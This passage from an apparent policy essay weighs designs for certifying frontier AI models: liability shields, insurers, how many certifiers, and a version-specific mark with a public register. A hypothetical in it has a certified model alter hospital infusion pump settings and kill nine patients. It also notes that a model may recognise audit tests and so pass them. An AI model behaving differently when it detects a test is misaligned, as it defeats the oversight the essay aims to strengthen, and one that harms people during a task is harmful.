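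Consumer lawyers added that courts can already treat compliance with a good standard as evidence of care. Under the final law, an audit is similarly "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. According to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), the Assembly passed the bill by 67 votes to 6 and the governor approved it on 9 September 2026. The law does not require developers to hire an auditor, so without the shield few may do so unless customers or government buyers ask for an audit.

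A liability shield would also hurt the mark's reputation. After a disaster, injured people would learn that the certificate that failed to protect them also stopped them from suing. Making certification a condition of government contracts, as Brundage and colleagues propose, would give developers a reason to join without taking anything away from victims.

### Should insurers run the scheme?

An insurer that pays for accidents has a reason to find out whether a model is dangerous. It can charge careless developers more, and the insurance provides money for victims, which PIP's insurance mostly failed to do. AIUC's insurance for certified agents is based on this reasoning.

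An insurer's incentive to prevent damage ends at the policy limit. If a policy covers up to $100 million and a model causes $1 billion of damage, the insurer bears a tenth of the loss. Insurers also set prices from past claims, and five models with no catastrophes provide almost no data. Some insurers have asked to exclude AI risks from their policies, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide on those requests quickly. An insurer that owned the mark might also prefer to settle claims quietly, although the scheme needs publicity.

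Insurance seems a good fit for frequent, limited losses, such as those from an agent that issues wrong refunds. For catastrophic risks, insurers could help pay for audits and use the results, but somebody else should decide who gets the mark.

### One certifier or several?

A single certifier has advantages when there are only five models to check. It would see every model and build scarce expertise, and developers could not look for a more lenient one. In 2025 Fathom thought only a handful of organisations could qualify under California's bill.

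A single certifier would be hard to remove, for the same reason that China would struggle to remove its leading certifier of electrical goods. No one else would be able to repeat its tests, either. Having several certifiers would solve that problem. If the scheme owner chose the certifier for each product, they would have little reason to compete by being lenient, which is the usual objection to having several. Two or three certifiers under one scheme owner, each repeating some of the others' tests, seems like the best compromise. Each would have a very small track record, which is another reason to publish their work in detail.

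### A mark, or just the results?

A scheme owner could publish test results without granting a mark, so there would be no mark for one bad result to discredit. The reports would show how a model did on each danger, how deep the audit went and how easily the model recognised that it was being tested. The large companies and governments that buy AI probably matter more in this market than individual shoppers, and they have staff who can read such reports.

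Ordinary users will not read register entries, and many will want a simple label, as some of Houde's refrigerator buyers did. Without an official mark, developers will also write their own summaries from whichever results look best. A sensible mark for AI would therefore be little more than a link to the register entry, with the date, the version, the level of assurance and a status of valid, suspended or withdrawn.

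### One accident under two schemes

Suppose a developer gets its model certified on 1 March. A group of hospitals uses the model to manage drug supplies and infusion pumps. In July the developer changes the safeguards. On 1 November the model alters the settings on several pumps, and nine patients die.

| Date | Yearly management-system certificate | Mark for a specific version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The certifier approves the company's procedures for managing risk | An assigned auditor tests the model for listed dangers, including tampering with medical equipment, and the results go on the register |
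| July | The developer notes the change in its own files | The developer reports the change, and the auditor repeats the affected tests |
| 2 November | The certifier learns of the deaths from the news, or from its client | The hospitals and the developer report the deaths, and the scheme owner suspends the certificate |
| 8 November | The badge on the developer's website looks the same as before | The badge reads "suspended", and a second auditor has the hospitals' logs and the July test results |
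| Early December | The certifier may have asked for corrections, but in private | The second auditor publishes its first findings |
| Next March | The certifier visits on schedule and may renew | The scheme owner has restored or withdrawn the certificate, or dismissed the first auditor |

A week after the deaths, the management-system badge still means that the company had suitable procedures in March. That may be true, but it doesn't help a hospital elsewhere that uses the same model decide whether to switch it off.

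The version-specific mark clearly warns that hospital but does not yet explain the accident. The developer may have hidden something, the auditor may have skipped the July retest, or the tests may have been too easy for the model to recognise as tests. Until somebody knows which, a reasonable buyer should cut confidence in the first auditor to about 32%, and its certificates for other models lose value too. If the second auditor finds that the model recognised a test, every certificate that relies on that test needs review, whoever issued it.

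Suspension would not switch off the model. The developer or a regulator would have to order any shutdown, and hospitals that rely on the model would need a replacement. The scheme also relies on somebody linking the deaths to the model within a day, which may be optimistic because pumps fail for many other reasons.

### Does a lasting mark simply promise little?

In the earlier cases, the marks that survived best often certified the least, as TRUSTe's seal did. The narrow, dated claim recommended here could also end up certifying very little if developers negotiate it down until no event could contradict it.

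The more useful a mark is, the more an accident can damage it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 90% of models are safe and a test passes all of them. If the test also passes 95% of dangerous models, a pass raises a buyer's confidence that a model is safe from 90% to only 90.5%. An accident should surprise hardly anybody, so the mark has little trust to lose. If the test passes only 20% of dangerous models, a pass raises confidence to 97.8%, and an accident would do the mark real damage.

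Survival alone is a poor goal for a mark. The scheme owner, not the developer, should choose which dangers the test covers, and must include the ones people fear most. The owner should also publish in advance what would make it withdraw a certificate. If no plausible event would lead to withdrawal, the certificate is too weak. The number of refusals is also a useful check, though a scheme with five applicants might have good reasons to refuse nobody for years.

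Even a good scheme cannot promise much about catastrophes that have never happened. It can certify that skilled people looked for particular dangers in a particular version of a model and did not find them. If the certified model then causes one of those catastrophes even though everybody followed the rules, the tests were inadequate, and buyers would be right to distrust the mark until the scheme has better tests.
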